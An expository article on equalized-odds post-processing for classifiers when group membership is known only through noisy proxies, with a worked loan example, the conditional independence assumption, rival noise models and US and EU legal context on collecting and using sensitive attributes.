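# Equalized-odds post-processing with noisy proxies for group membership

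## Equalized odds, and why group membership is often guessed

Equalized odds is a fairness criterion for classifiers, programs that make yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to grant a loan. It requires a classifier to make each kind of mistake, a wrong yes or a wrong no, at the same rate in every group, such as women and men. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) introduced the criterion and a way to enforce it on an existing classifier, by randomly changing some of its predictions with probabilities that depend on the person's group. This method requires knowing each person's group, but lenders, employers and hospitals often don't know it and use a guess instead.

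Some of the guesses are wrong, so the method changes some predictions based on wrong group labels. Awasthi, Kleindessner and Morgenstern (2019), in *Equalized odds postprocessing under imperfect group information*, describe the risk that a classifier corrected for fairness treats the real groups more unequally than the original classifier did.

### The two rates

Suppose each applicant for a loan has a label, Y, which is 1 if they would repay and 0 if they would default. Each applicant also has a sensitive attribute, A, which is their true group, such as their sex or race. For simplicity, A takes only the values 0 and 1. The lender already has a classifier that outputs 1 for "approve" and 0 for "refuse". We call this the given classifier, Ỹ, and it has not yet been corrected for fairness.

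Two numbers describe how the given classifier treats group a. The true positive rate, Pr[Ỹ = 1 | Y = 1, A = a], is the share of the group's reliable borrowers whom the classifier approves. The false positive rate, Pr[Ỹ = 1 | Y = 0, A = a], is the share of the group's future defaulters whom it approves. Equalized odds holds when both rates match across the groups:

Pr[Ỹ = 1 | Y = y, A = 0] = Pr[Ỹ = 1 | Y = y, A = 1], for y = 1 and for y = 0.

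Once an observer knows whether someone would repay, in other words, learning the person's group tells the observer nothing more about the decision. When the equation fails, the absolute difference between its two sides is the true gap. There are two of these, one in true positive rates and one in false positive rates, and Awasthi and colleagues call them the classifier's bias. The same definitions apply to the corrected classifier, Ŷ, which results from the random changes. (Hardt and colleagues use the hat and the tilde the other way round, which is a nuisance for anyone reading the two papers side by side.)

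Hardt and colleagues argue that simpler ideas of fairness do worse. Withholding group membership from the classifier fails because other features reveal it, so a model that never sees race can still act on it. Demographic parity, which requires equal approval rates across groups, also fails. A lender could satisfy it by approving reliable borrowers in one group and unreliable borrowers in the other, as long as it approved the same percentage of each group. Wherever the groups differ in how often they repay, demographic parity also rules out a classifier that predicts every repayment correctly. Equalized odds always permits that classifier. However, Hardt and colleagues cite concurrent work by Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan showing that a score generally violates equalized odds if each of its values corresponds to the same repayment rate in every group.

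Equalized odds depends only on the joint distribution of prediction, label and group, and not on the features or the inner workings of the model. When all three variables are binary, that distribution is a table of eight counts. If group membership is guessed, a wrong guess puts a person in the wrong cell of the table.

### Why the group is missing

The law sometimes forbids asking about group membership. In the United States, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's Regulation B implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Under *§ 1002.5 Rules concerning requests for information*, a creditor "shall not inquire" about an applicant's race, color, religion, national origin or sex, with some exceptions. Creditors must request such information for loans secured by the applicant's home, so that regulators can monitor mortgage lending, and lenders covered by a separate part of the regulation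 must collect it for certain small-business loans. A lender may also ask in order to test its own compliance, provided it tells applicants that they need not answer. As a result, a bank can have race data for its mortgage applicants but none for its credit card applicants.

The CFPB changed Regulation B twice in 2026, but neither change lifts the ban on asking about group membership. According to the summary in the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, the April rule removed the "effects test" and declared that the Act does not recognize disparate-impact liability, which is liability for a policy that unintentionally harms one group more than another. The May rule cut back the collection of small-business lending data, dropping some kinds of loans and the finer categories of race and ethnicity. On October 29, the National Urban League and an association of Massachusetts community developers sued over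 the April rule. They contest its provisions on disparate impact, discouraging applicants, and special credit programs for disadvantaged groups (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*), but do not challenge the ban on asking.

Mozannar, Ohannessian and Srebro (2020) wrote in *Fair Learning with Private Demographic Data* that credit card companies may not ask about race and yet have to prove that their decisions do not discriminate. Lenders still may not ask about race, but the pressure to prove non-discrimination is weaker now that the federal regulator has stopped treating unequal results as a violation in themselves. Intentional discrimination remains illegal. A lender that checks its classifier today does so more from choice, or from worry about other laws, than it would have in 2020.

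European law restricts the processing of "special categories" of personal data, including racial and ethnic origin, but makes an exception for work on bias. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act in July 2026. Article 4a of the amended Act, reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Processing of special categories of personal data for bias detection and correction*, allows providers of high-risk AI systems to process such data "exceptionally" to detect and correct bias. The processing must be strictly necessary, and the provider must be unable to detect and correct bias effectively with other data, including synthetic data. A European provider may therefore be able to obtain the true attribute, but must first show that other data would not suffice.

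In other cases, group membership is missing because of privacy concerns or a lack of foresight. *Estimating and Controlling for Equalized Odds via Sensitive Attribute Predictors* (Bharti, Yi and Sulam, 2022) gives the example of a public competition for detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays. Dozens of radiologists carefully annotated the images, but the organizers released them without the patients' age, sex or race, so nobody could check whether the winning models missed pneumonia more often in women than in men.

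### What stands in for it

A proxy, A_c (c for "corrupted"), is any guess at the sensitive attribute that may be wrong. Names and addresses are the most familiar sources. Mozannar and colleagues note that a zip code can reliably reveal race. Under Regulation B, a lender testing its own compliance may use surname or visual observation to fill in certain information that an applicant declines to give.

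A trained model can also guess group membership. Bharti and colleagues assume two separate datasets with the same features, one with the sensitive attribute but no label and the other with the label but no sensitive attribute. A designer trains a model on the first dataset to predict the group, and a developer uses it to guess the group for every record in the second. A company can instead pay crowdworkers, who do small online tasks for small fees, to judge the sex of the person in each photograph. It can also buy group labels from a third party and have little idea how the seller produced them.

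The last kind of proxy contains deliberate errors. In randomized response, an old survey technique, each person reports their true group with some fixed probability above one half and the other group the rest of the time. Nobody who holds the data can be certain of any individual's true group, yet the totals remain informative. Mozannar and colleagues set the probability through a privacy parameter, ε. With two groups, a person reports the truth with probability e^ε / (1 + e^ε), so reports are almost random when ε is small and almost always true when it is large. This provides local differential privacy, meaning that any given report is at most e^ε times as likely from a member of one group as from a member of the other. Mozannar and colleagues propose the method but explicitly leave aside whether it is legally feasible.

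How bad a proxy is depends on its flip rate, γ, the probability that it is wrong for a given true group and label:

γ = Pr[A_c ≠ A | Y = y, A = a].

With two labels and two groups, a proxy can have four different flip rates, which a single overall accuracy hides. A surname model might be right for 80% of applicants and still err far more often in one group than in the other. The flip rate in randomized response is known exactly because someone chose it, but the flip rate of a bought group label may be unknown. Bharti and colleagues' two-dataset setting lies in between. The designer can estimate how often the predictor errs overall and in each group, but cannot break the errors down by label, because no record contains both the label and the true group.

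### Three places a proxy can enter

Correcting a classifier uses group membership at three points, and a proxy causes different problems at each. Much confusion in this area comes from failing to distinguish them.

Fitting the correction means solving a small linear program to compute the change probabilities from past records. This requires the given classifier's prediction, the label and the group for each record. Applying the correction means using those probabilities on a new person, which requires only the prediction and the group, as Hardt and colleagues stress. The label is not available at this point because the loan has not yet been made. Measuring the gap afterwards again requires all three, with the corrected prediction in place of the original.

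An organization may have a proxy for group membership at one of these stages and the true attribute at another. Awasthi and colleagues study the case where the proxy is used only in fitting. In their example, an employer fits the correction on unreliable data, perhaps crowdsourced or bought, and then applies it to job applicants whose true attribute is easy to obtain or verify. Each applicant receives the treatment meant for their own group, and the only problem is that the probabilities were estimated from distorted records.

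Applying the correction with a proxy adds a second problem, because some members of group 1 receive the treatment meant for group 0. Mozannar and colleagues show that a classifier that uses a noisy attribute in its decisions can satisfy equalized odds between the proxy groups while violating it between the true groups. They find post-processing corrections like Hardt and colleagues' especially vulnerable to this failure, since these use the group in every decision.

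Using the proxy for measurement affects what the lender believes, but not anyone's loan. If the proxy's errors are purely random, the measured gap between the proxy groups understates the true gap, because each proxy group mixes members of both true groups, which pulls the rates together. In Bharti and colleagues' setting, the true gap cannot be computed from the data. A company with no access to the true attribute may well use one proxy at all three stages. Its audit will then look excellent whatever has happened to the true groups, because the fitting step chose its probabilities to bring the gap between the proxy groups to zero.

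### A running example

Suppose 10,000 people apply for a loan, with 2,500 in each of the four combinations of group and label. We treat these counts as exact to avoid sampling error, just as Hardt and colleagues and Awasthi and colleagues assume that the probabilities are known. The given classifier decides as follows.

| True group and label | Approved | Refused | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 0, would repay | 2,250 | 250 | true positive rate 0.9 |
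| Group 0, would default | 1,000 | 1,500 | false positive rate 0.4 |
| Group 1, would repay | 2,000 | 500 | true positive rate 0.8 |
| Group 1, would default | 250 | 2,250 | false positive rate 0.1 |

The true gap is 0.1 in true positive rates and 0.3 in false positive rates. Out of 10,000 decisions, the classifier wrongly refuses 750 people and wrongly approves 1,250, an error of 0.20. A reliable borrower in group 1 is twice as likely to be refused as one in group 0, and a future defaulter in group 0 is four times as likely to be approved as one in group 1. Despite this leniency toward group 0, the classifier is less accurate for that group, with an error of 0.25 against 0.15 for group 1.

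The lender does not see the true groups, only a proxy that is wrong at random for 20% of people. The flip rate is 0.2 in each of the four rows and does not depend on whether the classifier approved the person. Randomized response with ε of about 1.39 would produce this proxy, since e^1.39 is about 4 and a person then reports their true group four times out of five.

The proxy therefore puts 500 of the 2,500 people in each row in the wrong group, and 500 people from the other group take their place. The lender's file for "group 0, would repay" still lists 2,500 people, of whom 2,000 belong there. All four totals are the same as they would be with a perfect proxy, so the lender can't tell from them that 2,000 of its 10,000 applicants are recorded in the wrong group.

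## The correction when group membership is known

Hardt and colleagues designed their correction for someone who has a working classifier and would rather not retrain it. This section assumes that the lender knows every applicant's true group, both in its past records and when it decides on a new loan.

### Four probabilities

Hardt and colleagues call the corrected classifier, Ŷ, a derived predictor. It may depend on the given prediction, the group and a random draw, and on nothing else, so the applicant's income and credit history play no further part. With two possible predictions and two groups, four numbers describe any such classifier completely:

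p(ỹ, a) = Pr[Ŷ = 1 | Ỹ = ỹ, A = a].

For example, p(1, 0) is the chance that an applicant from group 0 whom the given classifier approved stays approved, and p(0, 1) is the chance that an applicant from group 1 whom it refused gets the loan. If the lender never changes a decision, the result is the given classifier.

Fitting these numbers takes only the eight counts of prediction, label and group, so, as Hardt and colleagues point out, an organization could do it under privacy protection. Mozannar and colleagues later adapted the procedure to group data randomized for privacy.

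### The linear program

A reliable borrower can end up with a loan in two ways: the given classifier approved them and the yes survived, or it refused them and the no became a yes. The same goes for a future defaulter. Let H(y, a) = Pr[Ỹ = 1 | Y = y, A = a], which is the given classifier's true positive rate in group a when y = 1 and its false positive rate when y = 0. The corrected rate is then

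Pr[Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = a] = H(y, a) · p(1, a) + (1 − H(y, a)) · p(0, a).

Equalized odds requires Pr[Ŷ = 1 | A = a, Y = y] to be the same for a = 0 and a = 1, both when y = 1 and when y = 0. That gives two equations in four unknowns, and many choices satisfy them, including approving everybody and refusing everybody. Among these, the lender wants the one with the smallest error, Pr[Ŷ ≠ Y].

Awasthi and colleagues write the whole problem out. With G(y, a, ỹ) = Pr[Y = y, A = a, Ỹ = ỹ], the share of all applicants who have that label, group and prediction, it is

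minimize Σ [G(0, a, ỹ) − G(1, a, ỹ)] · p(ỹ, a), summing over both predictions and both groups,

subject to H(y, 0) · p(1, 0) + (1 − H(y, 0)) · p(0, 0) = H(y, 1) · p(1, 1) + (1 − H(y, 1)) · p(0, 1), for y = 0 and y = 1,

with each p between 0 and 1.

The error formula starts from a lender that refuses everyone, which is wrong about every reliable borrower and so has error Pr[Y = 1]. If the lender approves people with a particular prediction and group, each future defaulter among them adds a mistake and each reliable borrower removes one. The coefficient for that combination is therefore the share of all applicants who belong to it and will default, minus the share who belong to it and will repay. Adding Pr[Y = 1] to the sum gives the corrected classifier's error. The error and the constraints are both weighted sums of the unknowns, so this is a linear program, which standard software solves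 exactly and almost instantly at this size.

In the running example the coefficients are as follows.

| Given prediction and group | Share who would default | Share who would repay | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, group 0 | 0.100 | 0.225 | −0.125 |
| No, group 0 | 0.150 | 0.025 | +0.125 |
| Yes, group 1 | 0.025 | 0.200 | −0.175 |
| No, group 1 | 0.225 | 0.050 | +0.175 |

Without the constraints, the lender would approve wherever the coefficient is negative and refuse wherever it is positive. This is just what the given classifier does, with an error of 0.5 − 0.125 − 0.175 = 0.2. The two constraints rule it out:

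0.9 · p(1, 0) + 0.1 · p(0, 0) = 0.8 · p(1, 1) + 0.2 · p(0, 1)

0.4 · p(1, 0) + 0.6 · p(0, 0) = 0.1 · p(1, 1) + 0.9 · p(0, 1)

### The geometry

The solution is easier to find on a plot with the false positive rate on the horizontal axis and the true positive rate on the vertical axis. Each group's treatment is one point, and a perfect classifier is at the top left, (0, 1).

Setting each of a group's two probabilities to 0 or 1 gives four extreme points. Refusing everyone gives (0, 0), and approving everyone gives (1, 1). Keeping the given classifier's decisions leaves its rates unchanged, and reversing every decision subtracts each rate from 1. Any other choice of probabilities gives a weighted average of these four points, so the reachable points fill the quadrilateral with these corners. For group 0 the corners are (0, 0), (0.4, 0.9), (1, 1) and (0.6, 0.1). For group 1 they are (0, 0),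 (0.1, 0.8), (1, 1) and (0.9, 0.2).

Equalized odds requires both groups to be at the same point, which must lie in both regions. Such a point always exists, because every region contains the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1), where the decision carries no information about repayment. The lender chooses the point in the overlap with the smallest error. Here half the applicants would repay, so this is the point where the true positive rate exceeds the false positive rate by the most.

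Neither group's original point will do. At a false positive rate of 0.1, group 0 can reach a true positive rate of at most 0.225, far below group 1's 0.8. At a false positive rate of 0.4, group 1 can reach at most 0.867, just short of group 0's 0.9. The best shared point is where the upper edges of the two regions cross:

- Group 0's edge from (0, 0) to (0.4, 0.9): TPR = 2.25 · FPR
- Group 1's edge from (0.1, 0.8) to (1, 1): TPR = 0.8 + (2/9) · (FPR − 0.1)

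The two edges meet at a false positive rate of 0.384 and a true positive rate of 0.863. Group 0's edge mixes the classifier's decisions with refusing everyone, so at this point a yes in group 0 stays a yes with probability 0.3836 / 0.4 = 0.959 and a no never changes. Group 1's edge mixes the classifier's decisions with approving everyone, so a yes in group 1 never changes and a no becomes a yes with probability (0.3836 − 0.1) / 0.9 = 0.315.

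On average, the correction changes 1,000 of the 10,000 decisions.

| True group and label | Approved before | Change | Approved after | Rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 0, would repay | 2,250 | −92 | 2,158 | 0.863 |
| Group 0, would default | 1,000 | −41 | 959 | 0.384 |
| Group 1, would repay | 2,000 | +158 | 2,158 | 0.863 |
| Group 1, would default | 250 | +709 | 959 | 0.384 |

Both true gaps are now zero, and the error has risen from 0.200 to 0.260. Nearly all of the increase comes from the 709 extra loans to people in group 1 who will default. The given classifier was good at detecting these defaulters and much worse at detecting those in group 0. The correction cannot make the classifier more accurate for group 0, so it reduces the accuracy for group 1 until the two match. The error rises from 0.15 to 0.26 in group 1 and from 0.25 to 0.26 in group 0.

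Hardt and colleagues also define a weaker criterion, equal opportunity, which equalizes only the true positive rates. In the running example, it raises the error much less than equalized odds does. The correction keeps each yes in group 0 with probability 0.889 and changes nothing in group 1, which gives an error of 0.214. Most of the error that equalized odds adds here therefore comes from equalizing the false positive rates.

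### When there is more than one best answer

The program can have more than one optimal solution. Awasthi and colleagues give the case where half the people have each label. In that case, adding the same constant to all four probabilities of an optimal solution gives another optimal solution, provided they all stay between 0 and 1, because the extra correct approvals exactly cancel the extra wrong ones. No such shift is possible in the running example, since p(0, 0) is already 0 and p(1, 1) is already 1, and its solution is unique.

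Ties can also come from the losses assigned to mistakes. Hardt and colleagues let the lender assign any loss to each kind of mistake, and the program stays linear. In the running example, if a wrong approval has exactly 2.25 times the loss of a wrong refusal, refusing everyone has the same expected loss as the solution above, as does every mixture of the two. If the ratio is any higher, refusing everyone is the optimal way to satisfy equalized odds, even though the given classifier still identifies good borrowers in group 1 quite well. When a constant prediction like this is among the optimal solutions, Awasthi and colleagues assume the method returns it.

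### Scores and thresholds

Many classifiers produce a score and compare it with a threshold to get a yes or no. Hardt and colleagues extend the method to scores. Each threshold gives a group one point in the same picture, and all the thresholds together trace the group's ROC curve. If the groups' curves cross at a useful point, the lender can use a different fixed threshold for each group, without randomness. Otherwise it picks two thresholds for a group. Applicants above both get a loan, those below both do not, and those in between get one with a fixed probability. This lets a group reach any point between its curve and the diagonal, and the best shared point lies on the lowest of the curves.

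Hardt, Price and Srebro tested the correction on 301,536 credit scores from 2003, using four racial groups and a lender for whom a loan is worthwhile only if the borrower has at least an 82% chance of not defaulting. A single threshold for everyone earned 99.3% of the maximum profit, equal opportunity 92.8%, equalized odds 80.2% and demographic parity 69.8%. Equalized odds reduced profit because it held every group to the accuracy of the group that the scores predicted worst.

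### Is the corrected classifier far from the best fair one?

The correction only adjusts the given classifier's output, so it cannot recover useful information that the classifier has discarded. *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2017) shows how severe this problem can be. In its example, there is one feature, X, and half the people have each label. The group matches the label with probability 1 − ε and the feature matches it with probability 1 − 2ε, where ε is small. With ε = 0.05, the group matches the label 95% of the time and the feature 90%. The most accurate classifier ignores the feature and predicts yes for everyone in group 1 and no for everyone in group 0.

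Both groups' original points are at ends of the diagonal, so the correction can only reach points on the diagonal, and every fair choice does no better than chance, with an error of 0.5. Yet a classifier that used the feature alone would satisfy equalized odds with an error of 0.1. Woodworth and colleagues conclude that fairness has to be imposed during training.

The example depends on reducing the prediction to a yes or no before correcting it. If the lender had kept the best possible score, the probability of repayment given both group and feature, people whose feature is 1 would score higher within each group than people whose feature is 0. A separate threshold in each group would then recover the feature, and so the good fair classifier. Hardt and colleagues prove more generally that correcting the best possible score gives the best possible fair classifier, and that correcting a score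 close to it gives a classifier close to the best, with a loss that grows in proportion to the distance between the two scores' ROC curves. Woodworth and colleagues accept the theorem but call it unsatisfying in practice, because nobody can learn the best possible score exactly from a finite sample. They also show that the problem returns, even with scores, if the designer restricts training to a narrow family of models.

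Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, trained and evaluated 11,000 models on six datasets of between 49,000 and 2.3 million records, mostly US census survey data. They compared 20 training methods, some with fairness built in. For each dataset, they took the most accurate model, regardless of fairness, and corrected its scores with group thresholds. At every level of unfairness, the corrected model matched or beat every other model they had trained, within the margin of error.

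Two details made the comparison fairer than earlier ones. Many competing methods only reduce the gaps, so Cruz and Hardt relaxed the correction to let the rates differ by a chosen amount, and compared methods at the same amount of slack. They also undid the fairness constraint in each competing model by choosing its most accurate thresholds, which showed how good the underlying scores were. In three of the five census tasks, a fairness method had produced the most accurate model, so such methods can help by finding better scores. Hardt co-invented the correction, but the code and detailed results are public, so others can check the comparison.

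This is a strong answer for someone who has good scores on tabular data. Cruz and Hardt did not test images or text, and their result doesn't cover a lender who receives only a yes or no from an outside vendor. The counterexample still applies to that lender. The lender in the running example can't tell from its table of counts whether a much better fair classifier exists.

### Is it fair to decide by coin toss?

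In the running example, all 2,750 refused applicants in group 1 get the same 31.5% chance of a reversal, whether they narrowly missed approval or fell far short. Refused applicants in group 0 get no chance. *Equalised Odds Is Not Equal Individual Odds* (Small, Sokol and colleagues, 2024) makes the same objection to the two-threshold version, using the same credit scores as Hardt and colleagues. A white applicant with a score of 49.5 has a 50% chance of a loan, the same as a white applicant with a score of 25 who is 6.6 times as likely to default. A white applicant with a score of 24.5 has no chance, despite being almost the same risk as the one with 25. Black applicants in the corresponding band have a 97.2% chance, which no white applicant is offered.

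The sudden jumps are the weakest part of this complaint, since an ordinary fixed threshold also jumps, from no chance to certainty. The flat band is more serious, because applicants who are told that a higher score is better can reasonably resent that it makes no difference between 25 and 49.5. Small and colleagues replace the fixed probability with a smooth curve that rises with the score and has the same average between the thresholds. The applicant with 49.5 then has 2.6 to 5.25 times the chance of the applicant with 25, depending on the curve. Accuracy changed by less than 0.02 percentage points, and the remaining gaps between groups stayed below 0.0002.

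Their curve still requires random decisions, and it needs a score. With only a yes or no, the lender cannot rank the 2,750 refused applicants. Some randomness may be unavoidable. Woodworth and colleagues note that for many distributions and families of models, the only non-random classifiers that satisfy equalized odds give everyone the same answer. Allowing a small gap between the groups' error rates reduces the need for randomness. If the lender in the running example accepts gaps of up to 0.05, it can leave group 0's decisions unchanged and reverse each refusal in group 1 with probability 0.278. The error is then 0.249 instead of 0.260.

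### May the lender use the group at all?

The correction can treat two applicants differently because one belongs to group 1, even if they have the same features and the given classifier refused both. In American law, disparate treatment means treating a person differently because of race or sex. *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (2025) explains that it requires an intention to discriminate, so most cases of algorithmic discrimination would not qualify, whereas direct discrimination under European law depends on the grounds for the decision. The correction is unusual among algorithms because someone deliberately writes the group into the decision rule.

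In hiring, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, in the U.S. Code (2011), forbids employers to adjust the scores of employment-related tests, use different cutoffs, or "otherwise alter the results" on the basis of race, color, religion, sex or national origin. This comes close to describing equalized-odds post-processing. An employer might argue that a machine-learned prediction is not a test in this sense, but relying on that argument would be a considerable risk.

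Federal lending rules now leave less room for using group membership. According to the CFPB, its April 2026 rule bars lenders from using race, color, national origin or sex to define who qualifies for special credit programs, which had been one of the few ways to consider the group openly. The rule took effect on July 21 (Cooley, *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*). Some states have moved in the opposite direction. New Jersey adopted a disparate-impact rule, and the Mortgage Bankers Association sued to block it, arguing that it pushes lenders toward race-conscious choices that federal law forbids (Romero (2026), *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). A correction that sets approval odds by race is a clear example of such a choice.

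Hardt and colleagues defend the correction on moral and economic grounds. When a classifier predicts badly for a group and no correction is made, the reliable borrowers in that group often bear the burden of the uncertainty. The correction shifts this burden to the lender, who can reduce it by collecting better data. In the running example, the lender could win back most of its lost accuracy by learning to spot defaulters in group 0. Hardt and colleagues recommend the correction only when investing in better features and data is no longer an option.

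They also show that the joint distribution of label, group, original score and corrected score isn't enough to tell whether using the group undoes discrimination or introduces it. They construct two situations in which this distribution is identical. In the first, the score adds a bonus for group membership to a neutral measure such as payment history, and the correction subtracts the bonus, which removes the influence of group from the decision. In the second, the score is based only on wealth, which predicts repayment equally well whatever the group, and the correction subtracts the same amount. This makes the decision depend on group, a step they describe as a sort of affirmative action. Telling the two situations apart would require knowing where the score came from.

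A lender could avoid the problem by using group membership only in training, to choose among classifiers that ignore it when deciding. The first step of Woodworth and colleagues' procedure works this way. The second step applies a correction like Hardt and colleagues', which removes more of the remaining gap but again requires each applicant's group.

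## The conditional independence assumption

A lender with a proxy can still fill in a table of eight counts, but the counts are for proxy groups instead of true ones. How much the lender can learn about the true groups from this table depends on which people the proxy misclassifies. Under an assumption about the proxy's errors, Awasthi and colleagues prove that a correction fitted on such a table, and then applied with each person's true group, never widens either gap between the true groups. A lender usually can't check this assumption with the data it has.

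### What it allows and forbids

Awasthi and colleagues assume that the prediction and the proxy are conditionally independent, given the label and the true group. For every combination of values,

Pr[Ỹ = ỹ, A_c = a′ | Y = y, A = a] = Pr[Ỹ = ỹ | Y = y, A = a] · Pr[A_c = a′ | Y = y, A = a].

In the running example, the proxy assigns 500 of the 2,500 reliable borrowers in group 0 to the wrong group. Under the assumption, its error rate is 20% for both approved and refused borrowers, so it misplaces 450 of the 2,250 approved and 50 of the 250 refused.

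The proxy's error rate can differ across groups and labels, but within each group and label it must be the same for refused and approved people. A proxy could misplace 5% of the reliable borrowers in group 0 and 40% of the defaulters in group 1 and still satisfy the assumption. But if it misplaced all 250 refused borrowers in this row and 250 of the approved ones, the assumption would fail badly. The flip rate would still be 0.2, so nobody could detect the failure from the flip rates.

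The theorem also requires that, for each label, the two groups' flip rates add up to at most 1 and each be below 1. In the running example, the sum is 0.4. When the groups are the same size, any proxy that is right more than half the time for each label meets both conditions.

### Why the measured gap is too small

Take everyone with label y whom the proxy puts in group 0. Let c₀ be the share of them who truly belong to group 1, and let c₁ be the share of proxy group 1 who truly belong to group 0. Under conditional independence, the classifier approves the misplaced people at the ordinary rate for their true group. Each proxy group's rate is therefore a weighted average of the two true rates:

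rate in proxy group 0 = (1 − c₀) · H(y, 0) + c₀ · H(y, 1)

rate in proxy group 1 = c₁ · H(y, 0) + (1 − c₁) · H(y, 1)

Subtracting one from the other gives (1 − c₀ − c₁) · [H(y, 0) − H(y, 1)]. The sum c₀ + c₁ is the contamination factor, F, so

proxy-measured gap = (1 − F) · true gap.

Bayes' rule gives F from the flip rates. Let γ₀ and γ₁ be the flip rates of groups 0 and 1 for label y, and let p be the share of people with that label who belong to group 1. Then

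F = γ₁p / [γ₁p + (1 − γ₀)(1 − p)] + γ₀(1 − p) / [γ₀(1 − p) + (1 − γ₁)p].

(In Awasthi and colleagues' paper, the theorem lists the two flip rates in the opposite order from the formula for F. The version here follows their proof.)

In the running example, both flip rates are 0.2 and p is one half, so each term is 0.2 and F is 0.4. The lender's table looks like this.

| Proxy group and label | Approved from group 0 | Approved from group 1 | Total approved | Rate |
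|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy group 0, would repay | 1,800 of 2,000 | 400 of 500 | 2,200 of 2,500 | 0.88 |
| Proxy group 1, would repay | 450 of 500 | 1,600 of 2,000 | 2,050 of 2,500 | 0.82 |
| Proxy group 0, would default | 800 of 2,000 | 50 of 500 | 850 of 2,500 | 0.34 |
| Proxy group 1, would default | 200 of 500 | 200 of 2,000 | 400 of 2,500 | 0.16 |

The true gaps of 0.1 and 0.3 look like 0.06 and 0.18.

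The measured gap depends on group sizes as well as flip rates. If group 1 made up only a tenth of the people with a given label, the same flip rate of 0.2 would give an F of 0.72, and a true gap of 0.1 would be measured as 0.028. Most of proxy group 1 would then be misplaced members of the majority. If the two flip rates add up to 1, F is 1 and the measured gap is zero whatever the true gap is. If they add up to more than 1, the measured gap has the opposite sign from the true gap, so the group that the classifier favors appears disfavored.

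A lender that knows F can undo the shrinkage by dividing: 0.06 / 0.6 = 0.1. Mozannar and colleagues do the equivalent for any number of groups by inverting a matrix of mixing shares. Under randomized response, they can also recover the sizes of the true groups from the reported totals. Division magnifies sampling error along with the gap, here by a factor of 1.67.

The conditional independence assumption applies to the given classifier. It stops applying once a lender uses the proxy to change decisions, because those decisions then depend directly on the proxy.

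### Rival assumptions

Randomized response satisfies a stricter condition than Awasthi and colleagues' assumption, because each report depends only on the person's true group and not on the features or the label. Any classifier that ignores the report therefore satisfies the assumption. A proxy that errs more often for defaulters than for reliable borrowers can also satisfy it, but randomized response cannot produce such a proxy. Mozannar and colleagues acknowledge that the weaker assumption is enough for equalized odds, but say it is unclear how anyone would ensure that it holds except by keeping the proxy out of the decision.

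In *Noise-tolerant fair classification*, Lamy, Zhong and colleagues (2019) assume that the features and labels in each noisy group follow a mixture of the two true groups' distributions, with unknown shares. Randomized response produces such a mixture, and they prove that the mixture also holds among people with a given label. Among those people, the two shares of misplaced people add up to F, and the gap is multiplied by 1 − F, as before.

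Their assumption is stronger than Awasthi and colleagues' in one respect, because it covers every classifier built on the features, not just one classifier's binary predictions. It is also weaker in that it describes each noisy group as a mixture of the true groups without specifying which individuals the proxy misclassified. It therefore does not strictly imply conditional independence, but the mixture alone is enough to produce the shrinkage.

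Lamy and colleagues use the rule in training. If a developer will tolerate a true gap of 0.05 and F is 0.4, the developer trains the classifier to keep the gap between the noisy groups below 0.03. Lamy and colleagues estimate F from the noisy data with existing methods. In one of their motivating cases, errors occur in only one direction, because patients without a medical condition readily say so on a form, while some who have it leave the question blank.

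Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019), in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, consider a harder case, in which one dataset contains decisions, labels and proxy variables such as surname and ZIP code, and another contains the proxy variables and race. They prove that the true gaps are generally unidentifiable, meaning that different gaps fit both datasets equally well, however large the datasets are. The exception is when the proxy variables perfectly predict either the group or the outcomes.

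An extra assumption would fix this, namely that the label and the prediction are independent of the true group given the proxy variables. Kallus and colleagues consider this case. Awasthi and colleagues swap the roles of group and proxy, assuming that the prediction is independent of the proxy given the true group and the label.

Neither assumption implies the other. In the running example, randomized response satisfies Awasthi and colleagues' version but not Kallus and colleagues'. Among the reliable borrowers in proxy group 0, the classifier approves 90% of those who truly belong to group 0 and 80% of the rest, so approval still depends on the true group. Kallus and colleagues consider their own condition too unrealistic to rely on, because a surname and an address are unlikely to capture everything that connects race with loan outcomes.

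A measured gap can understate or overstate the true gap, depending on which of the two assumptions holds. *Measuring Fairness of Rankings under Noisy Sensitive Information* (Ghazimatin, Kleindessner and colleagues, 2022) compares them for rankings, where the gap is the difference between how often each group's members outrank the other's. If the groups are equal in size, the flip rate is 0.2 and the measured gap is 0.06, then the true gap is 0.1 when the proxy is independent of the score given the true group, but 0.036 when the true group is independent of the score given the proxy. Ghazimatin and colleagues expect the second assumption to hold when the score depends on group only through the proxy, as it might in a model that takes a predicted group as an input.

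They also show why we cannot tell from the scores and the proxy which assumption is right. In one construction, group membership is a coin toss unrelated to the score, and the proxy marks everyone who scores in the top half. In the other, every member of group 1 outscores every member of group 0, and the proxy is perfect. The scores and proxies are identical in both, although the first ranking is perfectly fair and the second is as unfair as possible.

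### Addresses

The best-known proxy for race in American lending is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). It starts from census data on the racial make-up of people with the applicant's surname, then updates that using where members of each race live. The CFPB used BISG in the analysis behind a $98 million settlement with Ally Bank over auto loans. Critics pointed to studies in which BISG exaggerated racial gaps, whereas errors that satisfied conditional independence would have made the gaps look smaller.

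*Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) explains how a proxy can distort a measured disparity under the common practice of assigning each person to a group when the estimated probability passes a threshold. In its simplest example, a high-income neighborhood has 70 people from group 0 and 30 from group 1, a low-income neighborhood has the reverse, and a lender approves everyone in the first and no one in the second. The true approval rates are 70% and 30%, a gap of 40 points. The proxy assigns all residents to their neighborhood's majority group, so the measured gap is 100 points. Every misclassified member of group 1 has a loan and no misclassified member of group 0 does, so within each group the lender's decision exactly predicts who is misclassified.

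In a second example, the lender favors group 1 within each neighborhood. It approves 80% of group 1 and 70% of the other group in the richer neighborhood, and 30% and 20% in the poorer one. The true gap is 10 points, but the measured gap is 46 points.

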